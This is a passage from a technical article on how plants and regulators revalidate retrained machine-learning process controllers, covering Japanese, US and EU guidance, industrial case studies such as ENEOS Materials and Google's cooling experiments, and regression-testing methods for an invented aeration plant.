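| The same, if those at risk can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of grades correspond to closed-loop authority and advisory mode. Suppose a wrong temperature target could foul a heat exchanger on the distillation column, at a cost of 5 million yen, but could not injure anyone. In advisory mode, the controller gets grade 0.2. In closed loop, the plant must first do a SIL assessment. The grade is then 0.2 if the controller needs no SIL and 1 if it needs SIL 1.

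An "external safety mechanism" can lower the grade by one step, from 0.2 to 0.1 in the advisory case. This is conventional software or hardware that monitors the learned component's output and limits or overrides it when necessary. The software that enforces the oxygen limits at the aeration plant does this. To qualify for the reduction, engineers would have to base its design on a SIL assessment and keep it running at all times. The reduction is not available where the table requires a SIL assessment of the whole system.

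The safety grade can fall to 0 if interlocks and other safety systems that work independently of the learned component are reliable enough to prevent any injury or significant damage from a wrong output. This may be true of many optimising controllers. The remaining requirements then depend on a second grade, for performance, which the plant owner and the vendor set by agreement, so their contract largely determines how strict the tests after retraining must be.

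The higher of the two grades determines which of three levels of quality requirements applies. Each level has provisions for retraining away from the live process:

- At level 1, engineers apply the same kind of quality management to the retrained model as to the original, including its data, accuracy and stability.
- At level 2, they also run regression tests before the update, using the test data from the original development and refreshing it where necessary.
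- At level 3, they use data from operation as well as the original test data and regularly updated test sets.

Level 1 corresponds to a risk grade of 0.1, level 2 to 0.2 and level 3 to 1. Separate provisions cover models that learn during operation.

The level 2 test can detect where the retrained column controller has become worse, but only under conditions covered by the original test data. That data may not include the conditions that led the engineers to retrain. Level 3 partly solves this problem by adding data from operation, although the plant recorded that data while the old version was in control.

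The Liaison Council also supplies a checklist for every level. Engineers should ask whether any loss of performance relative to the old model is acceptable, how they will deliver the retrained model, and whether they can roll back quickly if it causes problems. Under the checklist for optimising operation, they should update the model when equipment or operating procedures change. If a plant installs a new blower, leaving the controller alone may therefore need more justification than retraining it.

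After an update, the system goes back to the testing and acceptance phase. Quality-assurance staff test whether the learned component still meets its required grade, and plant-system and safety staff review the results. An acceptance inspection of the whole system follows. This is the closest the guidelines come to requiring a repeat of the original rollout, but they do not mention shadow or advisory operation in this phase, and each company sets its own standards for the acceptance inspection. A company whose standards include a month of advisory operation would have to repeat that month, while another could finish the phase with offline tests.

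The assessment applies to one plant at a time. If a vendor retrains a model that ten plants use, the Liaison Council expects ten assessments, because the same wrong output can do different harm at each site. Passing the assessment does not replace management of change, which the guidelines require when introducing a learned component leads to changes in facilities, systems or procedures. The guidelines do not describe how to carry it out.

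### The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which cyber-security agencies in seven countries wrote together, covers more kinds of infrastructure than the Japanese guidelines but gives much less detail on retraining. It is also voluntary. The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, so they are already somewhat wary of the controllers discussed here.

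The agencies advise operators to test an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly, and then on more realistic systems outside production, including real control hardware connected to a simulated process. The system should enter production only after sufficient testing of this kind, and should then be tested further. This advice covers the introduction of AI, and the agencies don't specify how much of the testing operators should repeat after an update. Elsewhere they recommend validating models in simulated environments before deployment as a continuing practice, which would naturally include retrained versions.

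The agencies do not say whether "additional testing" in production means shadow mode or a closely watched period in closed loop. It could well mean shadow mode, since that is the obvious way to test a controller on live data without letting it act.

Section 4.1, on monitoring, recommends that operators keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and maintain a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that they know when to restore a backup. It also recommends setting operating bounds to detect drift and model changes that affect safety or performance. For a retrained aeration controller, the known good state might be the whole previous version rather than the weights alone, because the old weights could fail if engineers had since rescaled the ammonia signal.

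The agencies also recommend thresholds for returning to non-AI control when performance or safety falls too low. The aeration plant could switch to its fixed oxygen target whenever outlet ammonia reached 80% of the limit. This would contain some of the damage from a bad version, but ammonia responds slowly to oxygen. If too little air takes nearly four hours to affect ammonia, a delay like the one in Denver, the new version will have made about 15 decisions before the effect of the first can trigger the switch.

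Section 4.2 recommends that plants add AI failures to their existing safety and incident-response procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. An update can make these instructions out of date. For example, if operators learned to bypass the old version by switching off one signal and the new version uses two, the plant has to change the instructions and retrain the operators. OSHA's rule on managing changes would require both steps at a plant it covers.

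### European product law

A different issue under European product law is whether an updated system is still the one its provider originally assessed. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Safety components of machinery, pressure equipment and certain other products are also high-risk if an outside body must assess the product.

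The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A controller that only saves power at a waterworks probably does not qualify, although one could argue that it does if a bad setpoint could burst a water main and so endanger people or property. The aeration controller is even less likely to qualify, because treating sewage is not obviously part of supplying water. A chemical plant's optimiser is high-risk only if it counts as a safety component of one of the listed products.

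Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", and the provider must show in that assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, the Act excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The US Food and Drug Administration has a comparable arrangement for planned changes to medical devices. A 2025 draft of Annex 22 to the EU's rules on making medicines would exclude models that learn in service from critical uses.

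A provider could therefore plan for retraining, for example by describing a yearly retraining with the same inputs, reward and limits and listing the tests each new version must pass. A version produced and tested this way would not need a new conformity assessment. Adding an input would be outside the plan, but would count as a substantial modification only if it also affected compliance or changed the system's purpose. A utility that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the provider's duties.

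Even a new conformity assessment would not necessarily require returning the controller to shadow mode. For safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply, providers carry out the assessment themselves. They must show that the system is accurate and robust enough, but they have considerable freedom in how they do so.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the infrastructure systems and from 2 August 2027 to safety components of regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The current text of the Act gives the dates in force. High-risk systems already in service before the duties apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an update can bring an older controller within the Act's scope. Routine retraining may not be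 such a change, but replacing the network with a new type and giving it more authority could be.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the older Machinery Directive governs new machines. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. It does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps adjusting its weights in service, but it is debatable whether it covers one that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. This question does not arise for the aeration controller because it performs no safety function, even though the blower it influences is a machine.

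The regulation defines substantial modification more narrowly. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require additional protection, such as a new guard or protective device that involves changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A retrained optimiser that runs a blower harder would not meet this definition if the blower's existing protection can handle the change. The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions uploaded after the machine enters service, kept available for five years after each upload.

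### Who decides on shadow and advisory mode?

Regulators largely let the plant decide how to revalidate a retrained controller, and there are reasons to do so. A month in shadow mode might be excessive for a cooling system that can return to fixed setpoints in seconds, and too short for a column whose feed changes with the seasons. Requiring a fixed period would also discourage plants from retraining a controller that had drifted, even though retraining can improve performance, as it did for the flow controller of Cavallazzi and colleagues.

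The Japanese table gives plants a reason to use advisory mode. In the heat-exchanger example, the retrained column controller needs a SIL assessment before it can act directly on the plant, but only grade 0.2 if an operator confirms each target. A plant that had to redo the assessment after a major update could run the new version in advisory mode in the meantime, but it would still have to complete the assessment before letting the controller act directly again.

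A plant can also make shadow or advisory operation compulsory by writing it into its management-of-change procedures, because OSHA requires employers to implement those procedures as well as write them. If the procedure at the hexane plant includes two weeks in shadow mode after every retraining, engineers who skip those weeks may be breaking the federal rule, even though shadow mode does not appear in the rule. A cautious legal department might therefore want to keep the procedure vague.

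## What have plants and vendors done when they updated a controller?

Like learned controllers, model predictive controllers depend on models that go out of date, so engineers have been replacing those models for decades and have published how they do it. Accounts of updates to learned controllers are much less detailed, and most come from the companies that built or bought the controllers.

### Updating a predictive controller

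Liu and Sharma's *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes* describes the model that such a controller typically uses. Engineers raise one input, such as a steam flow, by one unit and record the curve of an output, such as a temperature, until it settles. The gain is the final change in the output per unit of input. In one example, the output has changed by 1.25 units when it settles after 12 hours, so the gain is 1.25. The full model has a curve like this for every input that noticeably affects an output.

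Suppose a predictive controller runs the invented hexane column, and its model has a gain of 2 °C for each extra tonne of steam per hour. To raise the temperature by 3 °C, it adds 1.5 tonnes per hour. If a fouled heat exchanger has cut the true gain to 1.5, the temperature rises by only 2.25 °C. The controller regularly adjusts its prediction to match the measured temperature, so it then adds more steam. This correction compensates for some model errors, but not all. If the true gain had risen to 5, the first move would raise the temperature by 7.5 °C. A controller that waited for the column to settle before each correction would leave the temperature 4.5 °C too high, then 6.75 °C too low, and the swings would keep growing.

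Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues explain in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015) that models go out of date when the feed changes, equipment wears or the plant adopts a new operating strategy. They cite a survey in which 33% of Japanese users named responding to deteriorating performance as a major problem. The oil company Saudi Aramco, where two of the four authors worked, had over 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities. Its front-line engineers checked every day or week how much each controller was in use and whether its variables were stuck at their limits, and specialists examined the models every month or quarter. Forbes and colleagues also recommend monitoring the base-layer loops, since a badly tuned loop can make a controller perform poorly even when its model is still good.

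Once engineers suspect the model, they usually need new data from a plant test. Ordinary records may not be enough, because plants can leave their targets unchanged for months, according to *Model Life Extension for Continuous Process* (2023). The records in the simplified aeration example had a similar defect, since oxygen changed only when ammonia did. In a step test, software makes small, deliberate changes to the inputs so that engineers can separate the effects of those changes from other influences. The test disturbs production, and operators have to watch the process while it runs. The control engineer Mark Darby, interviewed by McMillan and Weiner in *Model Predictive Control*, advised testing near the expected limits as well as at the normal operating point, and using preliminary tests to choose the size of the steps.

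Forbes and colleagues describe such a test at a Saudi Aramco refinery, on a catalytic reformer, a unit that makes high-octane petrol components. The software moved seven inputs at once for about four days while the controller kept running, and engineers began fitting new models after the first day. The original test, which engineers had run with the controller off, took much longer.

The engineers then had to decide whether the new models were good enough to install. Software graded each one from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on how uncertain its parameters were and how well it predicted the test data. The engineers used their own judgement to compare the new models with the old ones. Many practitioners make this comparison easier by using a simple model with only a gain, a delay and a time constant, which measures how quickly the output responds. For example, if the gain from steam to temperature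 has fallen from 2 to 1.5, an engineer can consider whether fouling would explain it, and if the gain has become negative, the engineer can reject the model immediately.

Most software packages can load a new model into a running controller automatically, but Forbes and colleagues insist that engineers first scrutinise any model that strongly affects control and understand how the process changed. They do not report how long it took in total from noticing the problem to installing the new models, or how the reformer's controller performed afterwards.

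They also mention no advisory period between these checks and closed-loop control. This precedent supports releasing an update after offline tests, but a learned controller may not meet the conditions it depends on. Engineers can compare old and new gains directly, but they can learn almost nothing about how two neural networks will behave by comparing their weights. The new predictive model also comes from a deliberate experiment on the plant, whereas engineers may retrain a learned controller on whatever data the plant happened to record.

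### The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

The best-documented update of a learned controller took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, using fluctuating waste heat. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady and save steam. The owner, JSR, worked with Yokogawa to have a controller trained by reinforcement learning operate the valves instead. In April 2022 JSR's synthetic-rubber business, including this plant, became ENEOS Materials.

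JSR described the first rollout to a council of government and industry in March 2022. According to the minutes, METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回）議事録* (2022), the team built a simulator from design data and checked it against plant records. A day of training in the simulator could cover a month of plant time. The team repeated the training several times and kept the model that did best against past data. They then installed the system at the plant and ran it in what was effectively shadow mode, feeding it live readings and two years of records while they checked its safety and made corrections.

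Next, operators entered the controller's recommended valve positions by hand. Product quality varied too much, and the level at the bottom of the column swung too widely. The engineers analysed the controller's behaviour, improved the model and chose the steadiest version for closed loop. They had therefore updated the controller before it first took over the valves, because of faults that the simulator and the live-data checks had not removed. This supports advisory operation, although the controller was new, not a retrained one with a year of service behind it.

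The accounts differ on how long this stage lasted. JSR told the council it took three months. The Control Global article gives six months, a figure from a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Sakura's figure may include time spent improving the model, but neither account explains the difference.

The controller then ran the two valves for 35 days (840 hours), all in winter, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Sakura, operators never took over and the column made no off-specification product during that time. JSR reported that the level tended to run high, though not enough to affect quality. But in Yokogawa's undated customer account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

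After the trial, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. The accounts differ on what happened next. METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第4回）議事録* (2023) records that ENEOS Materials reported to the council again on 17 March 2023. Thirteen days later, the company issued a press release with its supplier, Yokogawa (2023). Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, also discussed the project in an interview, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature*.

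| Account | Who is speaking | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| METI, minutes of March 2022 | JSR | The team still had to find out how much changes to the plant would affect the model, and planned to improve it. |
| METI, minutes of March 2023 | ENEOS Materials | After the restart, the controller stopped temporarily for a model replacement. It still ran for over 95% of the year. |
| Yokogawa, release of March 2023 | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa | The same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant. |
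| Hydrocarbon Processing, interview | Tanoguchi | The same model remained in use after modifications to the plant. |
| Yokogawa, undated customer account | Yokogawa, with plant staff | A new version with "even higher stability" began operation in April 2022. |
| Control Global, 2026 | Sakura | The controller has run for more than four years without model-related problems. Sakura mentions no replacement. |

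Two of these accounts describe a replacement and two describe the same model continuing. The old model may have worked after the restart and been replaced soon afterwards. ENEOS Materials' report to the council is consistent with this, because it places the stop after the restart. Yokogawa may also have meant that the type of model stayed the same while its weights changed. But Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, states in the release that the test confirmed the model could be applied "as is" after maintenance, which is hard to reconcile with new weights. It is unclear from the public record whether one fixed version ran for the whole year, and citing the year that way would conflict with the plant owner's report of a replacement.

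According to the customer account, Yokogawa produced the April version by modifying the model using what it had learned about the controller's behaviour in operation and data analyses from the plant. None of the six accounts specifies what the engineers changed, such as the reward or the simulator, or describes the tests that the new version passed. They may well have tested it thoroughly. Masataka Masutani, who led production engineering at the plant's owner, and Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the project for Yokogawa, had both served on the committee that drew up Japan's guidelines on AI reliability, which cover retraining. Tanoguchi also reports that Yokogawa consulted such guidelines when verifying the model.

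The dates rule out a full repeat of the first rollout. If the new version started on the last day of April, the latest possible date, the team had only 68 days after the trial ended. That is too short for a six-month advisory stage, or even the three months that JSR reported. The team could not have started such a stage during the trial, because the old version was moving the valves itself. They could have run the new version in shadow mode during the trial, or in advisory mode for a few weeks around the shutdown.

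The figure for the following year also supports this. If ENEOS Materials counted every day of the year, running for over 95% of it leaves at most 18 days out of service for all causes, including the model replacement. But the company did not define the figure and may have excluded days when the plant was shut.

By the time of the customer account, the staff were building yet another model. The current one kept the level within 5% of its target, and they hoped the new one would keep it within about 2%. They were not worried about the switch: "if it doesn't work, we can go right back to our current model." They added that they could stop the AI and return to ordinary control, and that the plant had separate safety instrumentation. Their confidence seems reasonable for a column where operators had controlled the same two valves by hand and a swinging level is easy to see, but it would be less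 reasonable for a process where a bad model does damage slowly.

In its *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024), ENEOS Materials listed the controller as in continuous operation and announced a second project, for which it was preparing training data. No public account appears to describe how the model that the staff were building turned out.

ENEOS Corporation, a separate company, has an AI controller on another butadiene unit, with 12 variables to adjust and about 25 to control. It told the council in 2022 that it had already done a hazard study and management of change for the unit. These were not enough to judge whether AI control was reliable, so it also worked through the Japanese guidelines. As a result, it stated explicitly that start-ups and shutdowns were outside the controller's scope, and developed a warning for conditions with too little training data. By the time it spoke to the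 council, the controller had completed a two-day run, and by March 2023 it had been operating continuously since January. The company planned to develop one model to stabilise a plant and another to make it more efficient, but the METI minutes do not record what it would check again when switching between them.

### Google's cooling controllers

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, by contrast, retrained their controller every day. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments run with the equipment maker Trane at two sites, a university and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each site had a plant that chilled water for air conditioning and a conventional controller that ran it by fixed rules.

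The learned controller chose new settings every five minutes, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its neural networks predicted how much energy a combination of settings would use over the next 15 minutes and whether it would break any of 24 limits on readings such as the water temperature. The software evaluated up to 100,000 combinations, discarded any predicted to break a limit, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. About 5% of the time, it chose a promising alternative instead, which gave the next day's training more varied data.

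Each day, the team retrained the networks on all the data collected so far, including about 300 new samples, so a three-month experiment could produce around 90 versions. During the experiments, the team also fixed software, relaxed some limits that had proved too tight, and several times revised the code that converted the chosen settings into equipment commands.

An ordinary accuracy test was useless for choosing between versions of the network because the historical data came from the conventional controller, which had kept many settings constant. Early versions predicted energy use well from the weather and the building's demand alone. Their predictions hardly changed when the settings changed, so the controller could not reliably use them to choose settings.

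The team therefore wrote tests based on a few dozen relationships that cooling engineers knew and the data confirmed. When demand was around 200 tons (a unit of cooling equal to about 3.5 kilowatts), two chillers used more power than one, but at 800 tons they used less. A test took a real data point, changed one setting and compared the predicted effect with the expected one. The team combined all the tests into one score, where lower is better:

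score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / scale

The scale makes different quantities comparable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching off the second chiller should save 40 kilowatts and the scale is 20. A network that predicts a saving of 2 kilowatts scores 1.9, and one that predicts 30 scores 0.5. The combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The team sometimes accepted a network with a worse ordinary prediction error because it did better on these tests.

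This is close to what engineers do when they compare the gains of a predictive controller. It suits Luo's networks because they predict the effects of settings. The aeration controller's network converts readings directly into an oxygen target, so engineers would have to test its simulator this way or devise other tests for the network itself. It is unclear whether the networks had to score well after every daily retraining or only after a change to their design. Luo and colleagues illustrate the score by comparing designs, which suggests it was only for design changes, but a daily automatic check would have been easy to add.

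The sites relied on safeguards around the network, because one trained on data up to the previous day could not have spent a month in shadow mode. The software could not choose settings outside fixed limits, and the building's own control system checked each command. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the learned one broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted settings. Trane and the Google team could also switch off the learned controller by hand, after which Trane had to switch it on again. Because the experiment alternated the two controllers by day, a poor version would normally have been in control for only one day.

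The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the conventional one at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within the limits about as often. Its advantage grew during the experiment shown in the paper, which could be due to more training data, the software fixes or the cooler autumn weather. The team could not compare versions in live operation because each would have had to run long enough to meet a range of conditions. The results therefore support daily retraining with a fallback as a whole, but do not show whether any particular update made the controller better or worse.

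The team observed that a chiller's own temperature sensor sometimes read 2 °F higher than the sensor that counted towards a 45 °F limit. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F and break the limit. Frequent retraining can help a controller adapt to such a change, but retraining that night would add at most a day of corrected readings to a much larger set of old ones. The controller might therefore need several days to adjust, unless the engineers removed the old data.

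*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the work with Trane as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count the cooling of Google's own data centres as reinforcement learning without a public primary source to confirm it. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, call their algorithm similar to the one in the data centres, which is fairly strong evidence that the data centres did use reinforcement learning. Neither source describes how Google checks updates to the data-centre controllers.

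### Imubit's continuous updates

Imubit sells learned controllers to refineries, chemical plants, cement works and mines. Its product uses one network, trained on plant records, to predict how the unit responds, and a second that learns to control the unit by reinforcement learning, with the first as its simulator. According to Imubit's *How closed-loop AI works in process manufacturing*, the model is retrained on new operating data as plant conditions change. Since the second network chooses setpoints without using a solver, retraining the predictor presumably doesn't affect the plant until Imubit also retrains the controller against it.

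The company describes the checks before a first launch in some detail. In *How a learned controller differs from real-time optimization*, Allison Buenemann explains that process experts review the predictor's results and retrain it with what they know about the unit. Once the predictor behaves as expected in a wide range of scenarios, the controller trains on millions of simulated situations. Engineers and operators can then test the controller on disturbances they know well to see whether it responds sensibly. A plant could repeat all of this offline for a retrained controller, probably with modest effort, but Buenemann does not say that plants do so.

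Imubit ends each stage of the rollout with a formal checkpoint involving leadership and operations. Retraining happens in the last stage, after launch, along with monitoring and periodic reviews. This order suggests that retrained controllers do not routinely go back to advisory mode, but the company does not say whether they do. It also gives no figures for how often it retrains, how long an update takes or how many retrained versions it has rejected.

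A 2025 article in the refining magazine PTQ about the Big West refinery in Utah lists "Continuous model updates" among the services Imubit provides. The refinery began with a fairly simple model on one distillation column, where operation improved within a day or two, and later used the technology across the site. The projects followed the site's change-management practices. The article does not describe an individual update, so it is unclear whether those practices required a review for every retrained model or only for each new project.

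Imubit may well have more experience with such updates than any other company discussed here. It has more than 100 controllers in closed loop, so retraining each just once a year would mean more than 100 updates annually. Publishing how many updates went through advisory mode, and how many the plants later reversed, would add more to the evidence than another account of a successful launch.

### Failures and water utilities

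None of these accounts describes an update that failed in closed loop. ENEOS Materials' predecessor found the swinging level while operators were still entering the valve positions, and Google's team found the networks that ignored the settings by testing them offline. Google's controller also sometimes had no permitted settings left and produced no action, which showed the team that some limits conflicted with one another.

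This does not imply a low failure rate, because developers, vendors and satisfied customers wrote or supplied nearly all of the accounts, and a plant that installs a bad version and removes it the same day has little reason to tell anyone. Such cases may appear in incident databases or in plants' own change records. Even a count of reversed updates would help if it came with the total number of updates.

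It is also unclear whether any water utility has published an account of replacing one version of a learned controller with another. The savings reported at EMWD, for example, are relative to ordinary control, so they don't show how one version compares with the next. Many utilities are public bodies that must release records on request, so their change logs could be a good place to look.

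## What can regression tests and proofs show before the new version reaches the plant?

Plant operators publish so little about the results of their updates that engineers who retrain a controller have to produce most of the evidence themselves. The cheapest way to do this is on a computer, before the new version acts on the process. Tests can reveal situations where the new version does worse than the old one, and proofs can rule out certain outputs for every reading in a given range. Their value depends largely on how well the simulator, or the property to be proved, matches the plant.

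### A test suite for the aeration controller

Suppose the engineers at the invented aeration plant have retrained their controller with a third year of data. They can run their first test without a simulator, using last year's records of 35,040 decisions, one every 15 minutes. They feed the six readings behind each decision to both versions and compare the oxygen targets, which takes seconds. The targets might differ by only 0.05 milligrams per litre on average but by more than 0.3 in 400 cases, 350 of them on cold nights with heavy inflow. The engineers can then examine the new version's behaviour in those conditions. If nearly every target has changed, they may have made a simpler mistake, such as rescaling the ammonia signal for only one version.

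Theory also gives a reason to concentrate testing where the versions disagree. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses problems small enough to list every state in a table. In its motivating example, two policies act differently only in states that rarely occur. A learner can estimate the difference between them by concentrating on the states that the disagreement affects, instead of measuring each policy in full. For the aeration plant, simulating fifty cold, wet nights would probably reveal more about how the versions differ than simulating another fifty dry afternoons.

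Replay cannot show how the plant would respond to the new version's targets, though, because every recorded state followed from the old version's targets. If the new version sets a target of 1.2 where the old one set 1.5, the ammonia level four hours later will no longer match the record. Offline tests missed the failure of Cavallazzi and colleagues' flow controller for the same reason. The engineers therefore need closed-loop simulation, in which each target affects the simulated plant and thus the next readings.

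A scenario consists of a starting state, a fixed series of disturbances and a rule for passing. It should run for at least a day, since oxygen can take nearly four hours to affect ammonia. An invented suite of 200 scenarios might look like this:

| Group | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days and setpoint changes | 60 | Operators hold the oxygen target at 2.0 for four hours during maintenance, then hand control back |
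| Storms and load peaks | 50 | Inflow triples within two hours and the water cools by 3 °C |
| Sensor faults | 40 | The outlet ammonia reading freezes for six hours |
| Actuator limits | 30 | One blower is out of service, so oxygen cannot rise above 1.6 |
| Past incidents | 20 | A factory discharge that once broke the ammonia limit |

To simulate a past incident, engineers can reuse only the recorded data that the controller did not influence, such as inflow, inlet ammonia and water temperature. The simulator has to recalculate oxygen and outlet ammonia because they depend on the controller. It makes sense to first run the simulation with the version that was in control at the time. If the simulated ammonia does not roughly follow the recorded ammonia, the simulator does not reproduce the incident well enough for the scenario to be used.

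A regression suite should include a larger share of difficult conditions than the plant's records do. Ahmed, Azzalin and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Manufacturing*, developed a learned controller for a furnace that heats steel rods at a Swedish forge. Operators there handle normal production easily with standard recipes. Most scrap arises when the plant restarts after a stop or when rods wait in the furnace at reduced heat. A suite drawn at random from such a furnace's records would probably consist mostly of normal production, where a new version is least likely to go wrong.

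The rule for passing each scenario needs to include an energy budget as well as ammonia, because a controller that always set the target to its maximum of 2.5 would pass nearly every test based on ammonia alone. Cavallazzi and colleagues similarly warn against measuring only how long their simulation ran before it broke down, because weaker control actions could postpone the breakdown while the estimates behind those actions got worse.

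The engineers should record constraint violations and equipment wear in every scenario. Violations include 15-minute steps over the ammonia limit, and also targets outside 0.8 to 2.5 that the limit software had to reject. For wear, a simple measure is the total movement of the oxygen target o over the day:

M = |o₂ − o₁| + |o₃ − o₂| + … + |o₉₆ − o₉₅|

A version that holds the target at 1.5 all day has an M of 0. One that alternates between 1.4 and 1.6 has the same average but an M of 19, and it will wear out the valves and blowers sooner. Denver's engineers had this problem when their ammonia controller set the airflow directly.

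Some useful tests check only the direction in which a controller's output changes, so engineers don't need to know the correct output. For example, if they take a recorded state and raise the inlet ammonia by 20%, the oxygen target should not fall. This is a metamorphic test. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys this method among several others, and Google's cooling team used the same idea on networks that predicted energy use. *Alteron* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to successive versions of text classifiers, using the same test set for each. Over three updates, the tool made 81 comparisons and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In some settings, retraining made the classifier more accurate on the original texts but less robust to superficial changes in them.

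### Identical disturbances and several training seeds

Both versions should face exactly the same storms, faults and sensor noise. Otherwise, the new version might look better only because it drew milder weather. The statistical gain from pairing them is large. Let X be the energy that a version uses on a simulated day, σ its standard deviation between days, and ρ the correlation between the two versions' results on the same day. The variance of the difference is

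Var(X_new − X_old) = σ_new² + σ_old² − 2ρσ_newσ_old

Suppose the standard deviation of daily energy use, σ, is 200 kilowatt-hours for both versions, because a wet Monday needs far more air than a dry Sunday. Suppose also that the new version saves an average of 20 kilowatt-hours a day. To measure that saving with a standard error of 10 kilowatt-hours, the engineers would need to simulate 800 days for each version if the two sets of days were unrelated. If both versions run on the same days and the correlation between their daily energy use, ρ, is 0.98, the standard deviation of the daily difference is 40 kilowatt-hours, and 16 days are enough.

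*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a starting state and a key that determines all the simulator's random numbers, so that tests can be repeated under identical conditions. In a plant simulator, the same key may not keep conditions identical. If the new version starts a second blower and the simulator draws a random number to decide whether the blower trips, every later draw shifts by one place, which changes the storm simulated for that afternoon. It is safer to generate the weather, loads and noise beforehand and store them with the scenario.

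A single run per scenario can still mislead when the result is close to the limit. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a tool for testing learned models of an environment. It runs each test under four configurations and keeps every result, because a summary can hide one configuration getting worse while another improves. It never counts an inconclusive or incomplete test as a pass. The aeration engineers need the same rule, because a simulation that crashes halfway through a storm could otherwise pass just because it hadn't yet exceeded the ammonia limit.

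Engineers should also retrain with several random seeds, even though the plant will install only one version. Suppose the old version passes 196 of the 200 scenarios and five retrained ones pass 197, 192, 195, 190 and 193. The first retrained version looks like an improvement, but the five average 193.4, so the new data probably did not improve the controller. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) warns that when identical training produces different behaviour, an apparent improvement may come from chance rather than the engineers' change.

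Installing the best of several versions is reasonable, but its score on the scenarios used to choose it will be too high. If ten retrained versions each had a 3% chance of failing any scenario, independently, they would pass 194 of 200 on average, yet the best of the ten would typically pass 197 or 198. The engineers therefore need a second set of scenarios, not used in the choice, to measure the chosen version's performance.

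Hussing's group also proposes a way to make the versions more alike. During training, two networks estimate the value of each action, and the method makes the policy choose more randomly where their estimates differ. This keeps separate runs from settling early into different behavior. On 18 simulated control tasks, with modestly more training, the method made policies from different runs far more similar, by a factor of up to about 100, and roughly halved the variance of their scores. Hussing's group compared runs on an unchanged task, so it is uncertain how much the method would help when the data or the simulator has changed between runs.

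### When the better version fails new tests

Suppose the engineers pick the version that passed 197 scenarios. Two of its three failures are scenarios that the old version passed.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 194 | 2 |
| Old version fails | 3 | 1 |

The new version would meet an aggregate threshold, such as "at least 195 passes" or "at least as many passes as the old version", but would break a rule of "no new failures". Its negative flip rate, as Yan and colleagues define it, is 2/200, or 1%.

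The total is weak evidence that the new version is better. The two versions disagree on only five scenarios: the new one passes three that the old one fails, and fails two that the old one passes. Five scenarios can't split more evenly than that, so the result would be unsurprising even if the versions were equally good. The threshold also counts every scenario equally. Few plant managers would accept the new version if the three repaired failures were dry nights on which ammonia went just over the limit for 15 minutes, while one of the new failures was a frozen sensor on a cold night that left ammonia over the limit for five hours.

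But a strict ban on new failures has its own problem. Suppose 20 of the 200 scenarios are so close to the limit that two equally good versions each pass any one of them with a probability of 90%, independently. The chance that the new version fails at least one scenario that the old one passed is

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 0.85

The rule would then reject an equally good controller 85% of the time. It would also give engineers a reason to keep the suite small, since each borderline scenario they add makes rejection more likely.

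*One Verdict Is Not Enough* takes a more sensible approach. It reports changes in individual tests alongside the change in overall accuracy, and treats a new failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. At the aeration plant, an engineer could rerun the two scenarios with different sensor noise, see how far ammonia exceeded the limit, and check whether the other four retrained versions fail them too. Retraining with a different random seed might help if only this version fails the frozen-sensor scenario. If all five fail it, the cause is probably the new data or the refitted simulator, which a new seed would not change.

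Before testing, the plant's engineers should decide which failures automatically block a release. For the aeration controller, these might be new failures that last more than an hour or involve a faulty sensor. The engineers could judge the remaining new failures individually and record their reasons. This rule would block the version with 197 passes, despite its higher total.

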